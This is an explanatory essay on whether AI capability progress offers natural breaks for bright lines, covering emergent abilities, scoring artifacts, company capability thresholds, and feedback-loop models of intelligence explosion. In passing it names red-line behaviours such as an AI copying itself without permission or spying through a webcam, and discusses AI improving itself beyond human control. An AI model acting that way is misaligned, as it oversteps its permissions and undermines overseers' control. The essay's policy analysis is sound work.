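# Whether AI capability progress offers natural places to draw bright lines

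## Bright lines, and what would make one natural

A bright line is a limit that people agree on in advance, along with the response to crossing it. Anyone can recognise a crossing without weighing up the particular case. The expression comes from law, where a bright-line rule has objective terms and leaves little room for interpretation. Its opposite is a balancing test, in which a court weighs several factors and may weigh them differently the next time. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a bright line, unlike a duty to drive with reasonable care. Writers on artificial intelligence more often speak of a red line, which strictly is a bright line that nobody may cross, though many use the two terms interchangeably.

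The case for such limits starts from the fact that companies build AI in small steps. A developer trains a somewhat better model, tests it, releases it, connects it to a few more tools and begins work on the next. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote its first safety policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By February 2026, as Anthropic (2026) recounted, they could browse the web, write and run code and carry out many-step tasks on their own. It is hard to identify a release in between at which anyone decided to take a grave risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) illustrates how small the steps can be with a company that, by releasing a system, might accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the system's help. A company can easily accept an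 increase of that size, and then accept another with the next model. Companies also have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, which is one reason the paper gives for deciding beforehand how to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

A bright line could go at a real break in AI progress, if there is one. If progress is smooth, a developer who reaches the line can always ask why it should not be slightly further on.

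### An early version of the question

Karl von Wendt's *Where are the red lines for AI?*, posted to an online forum on AI risk in August 2022, starts from the premise that people may learn to build an AI that threatens human existence before they learn to control one, in which case the only remedy is for everyone to refrain from building it. He assumed that two systems of the day, the language model GPT-3 and the game-playing program MuZero, were harmless and that a vastly superhuman AI with the wrong goal would be dangerous, and he asked where the tipping point lay between them. In practical terms, he asked what the drafters of a global law against "dangerous AI" would write in it.

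He rejected the obvious candidate, general problem-solving at human level, for three reasons. People might assume that such a system is as far off as a full understanding of the brain. A system could also do catastrophic damage with a few superhuman skills, such as strategy and persuasion, even if it could not recognise an image. And a machine that matched humans in every skill would already far exceed them in memory and speed. The line therefore had to be lower. To help find it, he offered seven properties: breadth of capabilities, complexity, opaqueness, knowledge of the world, strategic awareness (a system's understanding that it is part of the environment it plans about), lack of stability over time, and computing power. All seven come in degrees, and for most of them he wrote only that more means more dangerous. He expected grey areas and left open whether any property has an absolute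 threshold.

Von Wendt deliberately left access to the internet and other outside connections off the list of properties. He argued that an AI that would be dangerous with internet access is dangerous without it, just as dynamite is dangerous with no match nearby. A commenter objected that dynamite has its full explosive potential from the day it is made, whereas a learning system acquires much of its potential through contact with the outside world. The disagreement affects where a line could go, because on von Wendt's view inspectors could in principle judge a system by examining it in the laboratory, while on the commenter's view they would also need to know what the system had been in contact with while it learned.

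Von Wendt hoped that a shared understanding of what makes an AI dangerous might restrain developers for some time even without a law, just as people avoid eating unknown mushrooms without one. Another commenter asked how long it would take for somebody to build such an AI anyway. *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, a February 2026 follow-up on the same forum, was more pessimistic. It argues that people had expected a capability to appear, everyone to notice and something to change, but that instead the capability appears and people start arguing about definitions after the release.

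In game theory, the sort of shared understanding that von Wendt wanted is called a focal point, or Schelling point. It is an option on which people converge without communicating, because each expects the others to find it salient. The economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced the idea in 1960, asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not speak beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The booth is a better meeting place than many others only because it stands out and each person knows that it stands out to the other. A real break in AI progress would be an obvious candidate for a focal point among rival developers and governments. Whether an arbitrary line could also serve as one is a separate dispute.

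### Three kinds of break

A natural discontinuity is a break that exists whether or not anyone draws a line there. Writers apply the idea to at least three different things, and much of the disagreement about whether AI progress is "smooth" comes from confusing them.

One thing that could make a bright line natural is a sudden jump in a measured quantity, even if its cause changes gradually. As a pan of water heats steadily at sea level, its volume hardly changes until it reaches 100 °C. Then it boils, and each gram that turns to steam takes up about 1,600 times as much room as before.

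Another is a change of regime, in which a quantity moves only slightly but the system begins to behave in a different way. Epidemics are the standard case. Suppose that a hundred people have a disease and that each infects 0.9 others on average. The next round brings 90 cases, the one after it 81, and the outbreak dies out after about 1,000 cases in all. Now let each person infect 1.1 others. The next round brings 110 cases, then 121, and if nothing intervenes the fiftieth round alone brings nearly 12,000. The infection rate itself has not jumped. It has crept from just below one to just above it, and one is the value at which the outbreak starts to sustain itself. (Feedback loops in AI have a corresponding number, the gain.)

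The remaining kind is a point of no return, after which nobody can reverse the effects. A species whose numbers fall from fifty to forty may recover, but it cannot recover once its last breeding female dies, even though that death reduces the population by only one.

Jumps, changes of regime and irreversible changes can occur separately, because the first concerns the size of a change, the second the dynamics that follow it, and the third whether anyone can undo it. Boiling is a jump, but the steam condenses again when it cools. An epidemic can take off with no jump in the infection rate, and a vaccine can reverse that change of regime by pushing the rate back below one. The loss of a species is irreversible and may involve no jump at all. Evidence of smooth curves in AI, however good, therefore counts only against jumps. A smooth rise could still carry a system past the value at which some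 process sustains itself, or past the last moment at which people could have stopped it. Conversely, a sudden leap on a test need not change anything outside the test.

The three also differ in how much warning they give. Anyone with a thermometer can see boiling coming. Epidemiologists estimate the infection rate from cases that have already happened, so they may learn late that it has passed one. Biologists may not find out that a species was past saving until its last members are gone.

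### What a line can refer to

An input-based line is defined by what goes into a model, usually training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act, for example, places stricter duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

A capability-based line depends on what a model can do, whether or not it has done it outside a test. Two common measures of capability are uplift and time horizon. Uplift is how much more a person can accomplish with an AI system than with other tools, such as internet search. The choice of baseline can determine the result. A model may provide a lot of uplift over a search engine but very little over last year's model. Time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where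 length is the time a skilled human would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

A behaviour-based line refers to what a system has done, such as copying itself without permission. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by Stuart Russell and eight other members of a forum council, sets out the idea and distinguishes behaviours from uses. A rule on how people may use AI-based video surveillance restrains people and is normally enforced through penalties after a violation. A rule that an AI agent must not spy through a webcam binds the system even when spying would help it meet a legitimate request, and regulators might enforce it through design requirements before release.

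Lawmakers have so far mostly regulated uses of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), whose sample includes India, Australia and the United Arab Emirates, counted 90 prohibitions on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes. Only a fifth of the capability prohibitions were binding, and two fifths specified a way to detect breaches. The international debate on red lines, by contrast, is largely about capabilities.

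Koessler and her colleagues compare compute and capability as proxies for risk, which is what people ultimately care about. Regulators can measure compute easily and forecast it before training begins, but it is a very imperfect guide to danger, so the three authors would use it only as a first filter. Capability tracks risk more closely, though it leaves out how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. Other industries set limits on risk itself. American aviation rules, for example, require that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. Such estimates are still highly unreliable for AI, so Koessler and her colleagues recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability limits, and then rely mainly on the latter.

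A recent proposal mixes these categories. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and it suggests perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, as one of the common yardsticks. A general measure of predictive skill would therefore help set the point at which developers must show that their oversight still works. OpenAI adds that the limits could evolve as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow. A moving limit can still be a bright line as long as everyone knows where it is before a model reaches it.

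### Capability thresholds in company policies

Developers' own safety policies draw lines at capability thresholds, which are levels of ability named in advance. The policies make if-then commitments: if a model reaches a threshold, the developer must apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic published such a policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, and sixteen companies agreed at a 2024 summit in South Korea to set thresholds for intolerable risk. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For a model at that level, the company promises to filter dangerous content, control who may bypass the filters, and protect the model from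 theft. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy went further, committing Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

Few of these thresholds are fully bright. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic had quantified one of its thresholds, on the acceleration of AI research, fairly precisely but had not indicated how it would measure it, and that the others had no numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes definitions across the industry as largely qualitative or capability-based.

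Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would also mark moments when other companies and governments would see the evidence and act together. In its February 2026 review, it reported that this mostly had not happened, because pre-set capability levels turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It gave the example of biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but considered its uncertainty a weak basis for asking the rest of the industry to do the same.

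A developer can sometimes judge that a model has crossed a threshold even when the threshold is ambiguous. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and required stronger safeguards. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework that contains the threshold.

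### Four tests for a candidate line

Four questions bear on any proposed line, whatever it refers to.

- Is there a real break at that place, whether a jump, a change of regime or a point of no return?
- Can people see the line before a system crosses it?
- Can outsiders verify a crossing, without taking the developer's word for it?
- Does danger begin near the line?

A line may do well on some of these and badly on others. The boiling point of water is a real break that anyone with a thermometer can see coming and a stranger can easily check. But it would be useless as a safety limit for bathwater, since water at 60 °C already scalds skin within seconds. Some of the lines the World Economic Forum group considered have the opposite problem. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is clearly dangerous, but Russell and his co-authors concede that it is difficult to define, because what counts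 as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge.

Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines on autonomous AI research would govern it effectively, and even supporters saw practical difficulties. A former researcher at a frontier laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". One participant thought that the more concrete a line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the abstract risk behind it. If so, a line that outsiders can verify will tend to miss the point where danger begins, while a line that tracks the danger will require the case-by-case judgment that bright lines are meant to avoid. Another participant worried that a line drawn too early could hold back beneficial work.

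## Emergent abilities: whether capability jumps as models grow

The best-known claim of a jump in AI is that language models gain some abilities suddenly as they grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models failed at a task and larger ones succeeded. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They plotted test scores against scale, measured by training compute or by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For an emergent ability, the curve stays flat at the level of random guessing and then rises sharply. They called this a phase transition, the term physicists use for changes such as boiling.

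One example is arithmetic. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Another example is judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which had broadly the same design but about eight times as much training compute, scored above chance.

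Evidence gathered by Wei and colleagues shows that the scale at which an ability appears can shift, so a bright line drawn just below that scale can become outdated. On 14 tasks at which GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and Google's LaMDA (137 billion) did little better than guessing, a version of PaLM with only 62 billion parameters beat chance, perhaps because it had better training data. Training models to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only those with at least 68 billion parameters. A line there would have missed the 11-billion-parameter model from which another group soon got similar behaviour, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI then trained with human feedback, which human raters preferred to much larger ones.

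### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the tests. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. If a correct answer needs L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then the whole answer is right with probability p to the power L. Scale improves p, but a researcher who gives credit only for a perfect answer measures p to the power L.

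The same arithmetic applies to any task with L steps. For 32 steps it gives these results:

| Chance of success at each step (p) | Average number of failed steps | Chance that all 32 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.4 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 3% |
| 95% | 1.6 | 19% |
| 98% | 0.6 | 52% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 72% |

Raising p from 80% to 90% barely changes the chance of complete success, while raising it from 95% to 98% increases that chance by 33 points. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would report an ability that appears suddenly, but the middle column shows the same improvement as a steady decline in errors.

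Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the arithmetic of the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing marking but generated many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. A test of 100 questions cannot reliably distinguish a model that is right once in 2,000 attempts from one that is never right.

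Schaeffer and his colleagues also re-examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the original cases. Two marking rules accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there. One gave credit only for an exact match with the expected text. The other gave credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigned the correct option the highest probability, so a slight change in probabilities could flip the mark from 0 to 1. When they rescored the LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer, the jumps disappeared. They also produced new "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by marking them more harshly.

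"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" acknowledges that errors are not independent, and it does not claim that language models can never show emergence. Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring might hide gradual gains, but considered this an incomplete explanation at best. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the "Mirage" paper fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

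### When only the whole chain counts

The right-hand column matters in itself if harm requires completing the whole chain. Someone who must get 32 steps right, with no chance to repair a mistake, will almost always fail with a system that is 80% reliable at each step, but will succeed more than half the time with one that is 98% reliable. (One of the simulated network attacks that evaluators use to test models has 32 steps.) The consequences can therefore jump even if the underlying skill grew smoothly.

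Google DeepMind's safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), accepts this point. People ultimately care about the all-or-nothing result, and it is unclear whether they can predict it from the smoother measure. Researchers may also identify the smoother measure only after seeing the jump, too late for it to provide any warning.

Even so, the jump in consequences comes at different levels of skill for different tasks, so no single per-step success rate would serve as a line for every harm. To have an even chance of finishing a task, a model must get each step right about 87% of the time if the task has five steps, 98% if it has 32, and 99.3% if it has 100. The number of attempts also matters. At 90% per step, a single attempt at 32 steps succeeds about 3% of the time, but 20 independent attempts have about an even chance of at least one success. Danger therefore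 begins at a much lower reliability where failures have little consequence and go unnoticed than where one failure raises the alarm.

The formula also gives the length of task that a model can finish. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculated that a model with per-step accuracy p can complete tasks of up to about ln(s)/ln(p) steps at a success rate of s. For a 50% success rate, a model that is right 99% of the time at each step can complete 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time can complete about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. This is one way scores on short tests can level off while time horizons keep doubling.

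The formula assumes that p stays constant through the task, and Sinha and colleagues found that it does not. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them had less than an even chance of still being correct after 15 turns. Models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones, and making the models larger did not fix this. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have the problem. DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning, failed to carry out even four steps in a single turn, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. Those models are now old, but the comparison shows that a change in training method can produce a large jump in the length of task a model can manage, without making the model larger.

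### Whether anyone can see a jump coming

Developers can prepare for a jump if they can forecast it. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated why forecasts of multiple-choice scores often fail. On a test of school science, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer closely tracked compute on about 90% of the questions. When the researchers measured that probability relative to the wrong options, this was true of only 40%. A model can become more confident in the right answer and still get the question wrong because its confidence in one wrong answer grew even more. Using the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, which qualifies the 2023 argument by showing that a continuous measure can still be hard to forecast.

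In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found jumps that remain when performance is measured on a continuous scale. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that had not. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. A researcher who trains one model at each size, as is usual, may therefore see a sudden breakthrough because the model at one size happened to fail and the model at the next happened to succeed.

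The experiment also showed an abrupt change when the network reached three layers, where successful models first appeared, though this was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters when they partly reset small Qwen language models and retrained them 80 times on multiple-choice questions. Repeating the experiment on the largest models would be prohibitively expensive, so it remains unknown whether they behave the same way. If they do, two developers could use the same design, data and compute and end up on opposite sides of a capability line by luck.

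More recent work suggests that there can be a usable trend even where scores look flat. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues made difficult tests easier by giving models part of a worked solution. They tested Delphi, a series of models that differ mainly in scale, on school mathematics problems. Without help, the models scored close to zero until training compute reached 10²² FLOP. With a random half of the words in the solution visible, every model from about 10¹⁹ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. Scores rose smoothly with both help and compute, and a given amount of extra help was equivalent to a roughly constant amount of extra scale.

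The researchers fitted one curve to the scores of small models that had received help, then set the help to zero to forecast a large model's score. In their most accurate version, the help came from a stronger model that could see the solution and influenced the small model's choice of words. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they forecast the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. That model scored 25.9%, and their forecast was within three percentage points, while the standard method missed by 13. Across several model families and three tests, their median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard method.

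This weakens the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable in principle. A developer could use the technique to estimate when a model will reach a dangerous capability if it has reference solutions and a series of similar smaller models. Outsiders seldom have such a series for a frontier system. The tests also consisted of questions whose answers are easy to mark, and van Adrichem and colleagues only anticipate that the method will extend to long agent tasks. Surveys still differ in emphasis. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses abrupt and unpredictable improvements on particular tasks, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents their suddenness as contested.

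### How often other technologies jump

Past technologies provide a base rate for sudden jumps. The research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which one advance lifted a measure far above its previous trend. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the old rate. Chess programs, for instance, made a bit over five years of progress at once in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seemed rare. When the piece was written, the group had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases.

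In a later search, which Google DeepMind's paper cites, the group found several advances that each equaled more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure, but still concluded that such jumps are rare. These counts are rough because the researchers had to judge how to extend each trend, and because they looked for jumps rather than sampling inventions at random.

AI Impacts excluded cases where a measure first rises from zero, since every new invention would otherwise count as an infinite jump. This matters for bright lines because many proposed ones concern a first occurrence, such as the first AI system to copy itself without permission. AI Impacts argues that an important first would usually also cause a jump in some broader measure that people already track. For example, a new ability that transformed the economy would affect profits. But a first occurrence can matter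 to safety well before any broad measure changes.

AI Impacts also considered whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, might be an exception. It was unconvinced by every argument for an exception that it examined, though it called the question open. One argument was that humans are close to other apes in evolutionary terms but vastly more successful, so a small improvement in a mind might have enormous effects. AI Impacts replied that evolution was not selecting for the things at which humans now excel, and that human success may owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence. Another argument was that intelligence may rest on one simple algorithm that somebody will suddenly find. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things before, and large jumps are still rare.

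### Christiano, Yudkowsky and approximate continuity

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk, had the best-known debate on this question, most fully in written exchanges in 2021. Christiano expects gradual progress because, when many people are trying to build something valuable, somebody will usually build a slightly worse version first. He therefore expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is excellent at it. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even this gradual path would involve fast growth, since doubling in four years requires about 19% a year.

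Yudkowsky thinks AI could have modest economic effects until a system crosses some threshold, after which events would move too fast for the intermediate stages to show up in the economy. He objects that people can always find a measure on which past progress looks smooth, but only in hindsight. The two men disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its developers may have seen steady improvement between versions, but it looked like a leap to everyone else, even though much of the underlying technology was already public. Governments would have the same limited view of progress if a line depended on a company's unpublished results.

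Christiano and Yudkowsky's debate produced one clear forecast on which they differed. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI system would achieve a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky by only about two to one, the ratio of their forecasts, and it is a single test.

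Google DeepMind bases its safety strategy on a version of Christiano's view, which it calls approximate continuity. The company assumes that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. If so, it can test safeguards on present models and prepare for the next ones, rather than for systems of unlimited ability. The strategy can tolerate sudden gains if they are rare, limited to narrow abilities, and too small to take a model from being completely unable to do something to doing it reliably in one step.

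Most of the evidence in Google DeepMind's paper comes from broad measures. One study it cites predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within a percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's compute. In the literature on emergence, Google DeepMind's researchers found only a few cases in which performance went from chance to above 90%. The two they describe each involved a roughly tenfold increase in training compute, and a model of intermediate size might have scored in between. They also argue that large fields divide into many subproblems, so a breakthrough in one usually leaves the others as bottlenecks.

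The assumption does not cover calendar time. If AI systems took over much of AI research, research effort could surge, and capabilities could leap within months while still growing smoothly relative to inputs. Yudkowsky and Google DeepMind could then both be right about the same events. The leap in calendar time would matter more to a legislature that needs two years to pass a law.

### A composite index and a single test

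Recent figures for general capability look smooth or abrupt depending on the measure. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. According to its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), that model raised the best score to 167, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. That is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's figure of 14 or 15 for the recent trend.

The trend has become steeper. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found a similar change in time horizons. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, against about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. In both cases the pace changed without a jump in ability. Analysts needed many months of results to establish the change,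 and it does not identify a level of ability at which a line could be drawn.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve in full, look very different. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported a best AI score of 0.50% at release. In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported 30.2% for Anthropic's model of that name. On 3 September, less than six months after the test appeared, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7%.

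An index can hide such a rise. If an index is a simple average of 40 tests, a 62-point gain on one test raises it by less than two points. Epoch's method is more elaborate, but any broad composite dilutes a change on a single test. A steady index is therefore good evidence against a sudden leap in general ability, but weak evidence against a leap in one dangerous skill.

A single test can reveal a narrow leap, but the size of the leap depends partly on how the test is run. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and on the same day it scored 99.9% with different supporting software, which used features designed by OpenAI to manage the model's working memory. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare the model with others. Whether the model crossed a line at 80% would have depended on the software, so the line's drafters would have needed to specify that too.

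The rise on ARC-AGI-3 may not be the kind of jump that would undermine Google DeepMind's strategy, judged by the company's own criteria. The comparable scores passed through 30% on the way to 63%, and the index stayed near its trend, which suggests that general ability did not jump at the same time. But both series track progress by date, and to test approximate continuity, researchers would need to plot the scores against the computation, data and research effort behind each model.

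## Feedback loops that begin to sustain themselves

Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity is compatible with another kind of break. AI capabilities may rise smoothly and still feed a loop in which output becomes input. Such a loop behaves differently once its gain passes 1, meaning that each cycle produces more than was put into it.

The gain, usually written k, is how much further output one unit of output produces in the next pass through the loop. It corresponds to the infection rate in an epidemic. In a nuclear reactor, it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to.

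### The arithmetic of gain

Suppose one unit enters a loop in which each unit produces k more in the next round, where k is the loop's gain. The next round produces k units, the one after it k², and so on, so the total is S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … Everything after the first term is k times the whole series, so S = 1 + kS and, for k below 1, S = 1/(1−k). A gain of 0.5 doubles the initial input, a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by 10, and a gain of 0.99 multiplies it by 100. So if each case of a disease infects 0.9 other people on average, 100 initial patients lead to about 1,000 cases in all.

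The formula holds only below 1. At 1, each round is as large as the last. Above 1, each round is larger, and growth continues until something limits it, as when an epidemic runs out of people to infect.

| Gain (k) | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 100 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 170 | no limit |
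| 1.1 | 15.9 | about 138,000 | no limit |

The break is in the last column, where the eventual total goes from finite to unlimited as k rises from 0.99 to 1.01, no matter how smoothly k rises. But after ten rounds, the two loops have produced almost the same amount.

### The first reactor

In autumn 1942, a team under the physicist Enrico Fermi stacked graphite and uranium into a pile under a stadium at the University of Chicago. When a uranium nucleus splits, it throws out neutrons, which may split other nuclei. Each added layer raised k, the average number of new splits caused by each split, because a neutron then had more chances to hit uranium before it escaped from the pile.

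On 2 December 1942, according to Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then settled, as expected when k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, is below 1. A few nuclei splitting spontaneously kept the level from falling to zero. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. With k at only 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the total increase at about 16,000-fold.

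### From neutrons to intelligence

Yudkowsky (2006) compared AI to Fermi's nuclear pile in a chapter drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book published in 2008. In 1933, when splitting a handful of nuclei took hours or weeks of work, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power as "moonshine". Nine years later, Fermi's pile produced a self-sustaining reaction. Yudkowsky argued that an AI might likewise make a huge jump in intelligence after reaching some threshold of criticality. He thought sharp jumps were likely, but admitted that he could not calculate them from a confirmed theory.

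In late 2008, Yudkowsky defended the idea of self-sustaining AI improvement against the economist Robin Hanson in an online debate, which the two later published as a book. In a 2013 report, he asked how much further improvement each improvement brings when an AI uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. He called this return k and described a possible future for each of three ranges of its value.

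- **Well below 1, an "intelligence fizzle".** Many computing problems require exponentially more work for each further step in performance. If an AI that invests a million units of work gets back only the natural logarithm of a million, it gains about 14 units, and reinvesting those adds almost nothing.
- **Slightly above 1, an "intelligence combustion".** The world economy already grows roughly exponentially by reinvesting what it produces. AI systems would take over a rising share of its mental work, and growth would speed up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
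- **Well above 1 in a fast loop, an "intelligence explosion".** Humans have never been able to use their inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much steeper than humanity's.

Yudkowsky cautioned that he was not using the pile to argue by analogy. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to predict which pull of the rod would make the reaction self-sustaining, and nobody has a comparable theory of how hard it is to improve an AI. The pile shows that a smooth increase can lead to a qualitative change in behavior, but it is no evidence that the gain of any feedback loop in AI can exceed 1.

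The two cases also differ in whether the output can change k. In the pile, the bricks and rods determined k, and more neutrons did not change it. In a loop of AI improving AI, the output is capability, which may raise k if a more capable system is better at finding improvements, or lower it if the easy improvements have already been used up.

### Bostrom's crossover

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the speed of an AI's improvement as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply most of the effort. Bostrom's term "crossover" refers to the point after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does.

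*Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group, sets out the reasoning in steps. A system at human level would reach crossover within minutes to years. Optimisation power would then increase with the system's own ability, while recalcitrance would not grow much, so the system would become superintelligent within minutes to years of crossover. According to the guide, the most controversial premise is one behind the first step, that a high ratio of effort to difficulty before crossover means either that growth will be explosive or that crossover is close.

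Another objection, in *Superintelligence 6*, is that Bostrom gives no sense of how much the effort would grow or where crossover lies. Projects often attract more effort without coming to supply as much of what they need as the rest of the world does.

Crossover and a gain of 1 are different thresholds. Suppose people add one unit of improvement in every round and the loop returns a fraction k of each round's output. Output then settles at 1/(1−k) units per round. People supply one of those units and the loop supplies the rest, so the loop's share is k. The loop therefore supplies most of the improvement once k exceeds 0.5, when output is only about twice what people would have achieved alone. Crossover also does not guarantee acceleration. If each doubling of the system's ability also doubles the difficulty of improving it, a system that does all the work on itself improves at a constant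 speed.

### When the units are percentages

Economists who model AI research also place a threshold at 1, but for a different quantity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks by what percentage the flow of new improvements rises when the stock of past improvements rises by 1%, with human labour and computing power held fixed. If the answer is exactly 1%, the stock grows exponentially. If it is less, progress continues but the percentage growth rate falls. If it is more, the growth rate keeps rising.

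The chain reaction in a reactor just above its threshold grows at a steady exponential rate, whereas in the economists' model steady exponential growth is the borderline case. AI capabilities could be growing exponentially because companies keep adding staff and chips, even though the feedback loop would slow down on its own. A rule based on the economists' threshold therefore can't treat a steep curve as proof that the loop has crossed it. This is why Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if companies stopped adding staff and chips.

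### Large effects below the threshold

A feedback loop can have large effects before k reaches 1. Raising k from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the eventual output by ten, though the loop still cannot sustain itself. That increase might matter more to a government worried about the speed of change than a further increase from 0.99 to 1.01, whose effects could take decades to appear.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives an example of danger without a change of regime. If AI made research ten times as fast, a decade's progress would arrive every year, although the curve would keep its shape. A line at a gain of 1 would not prevent this.

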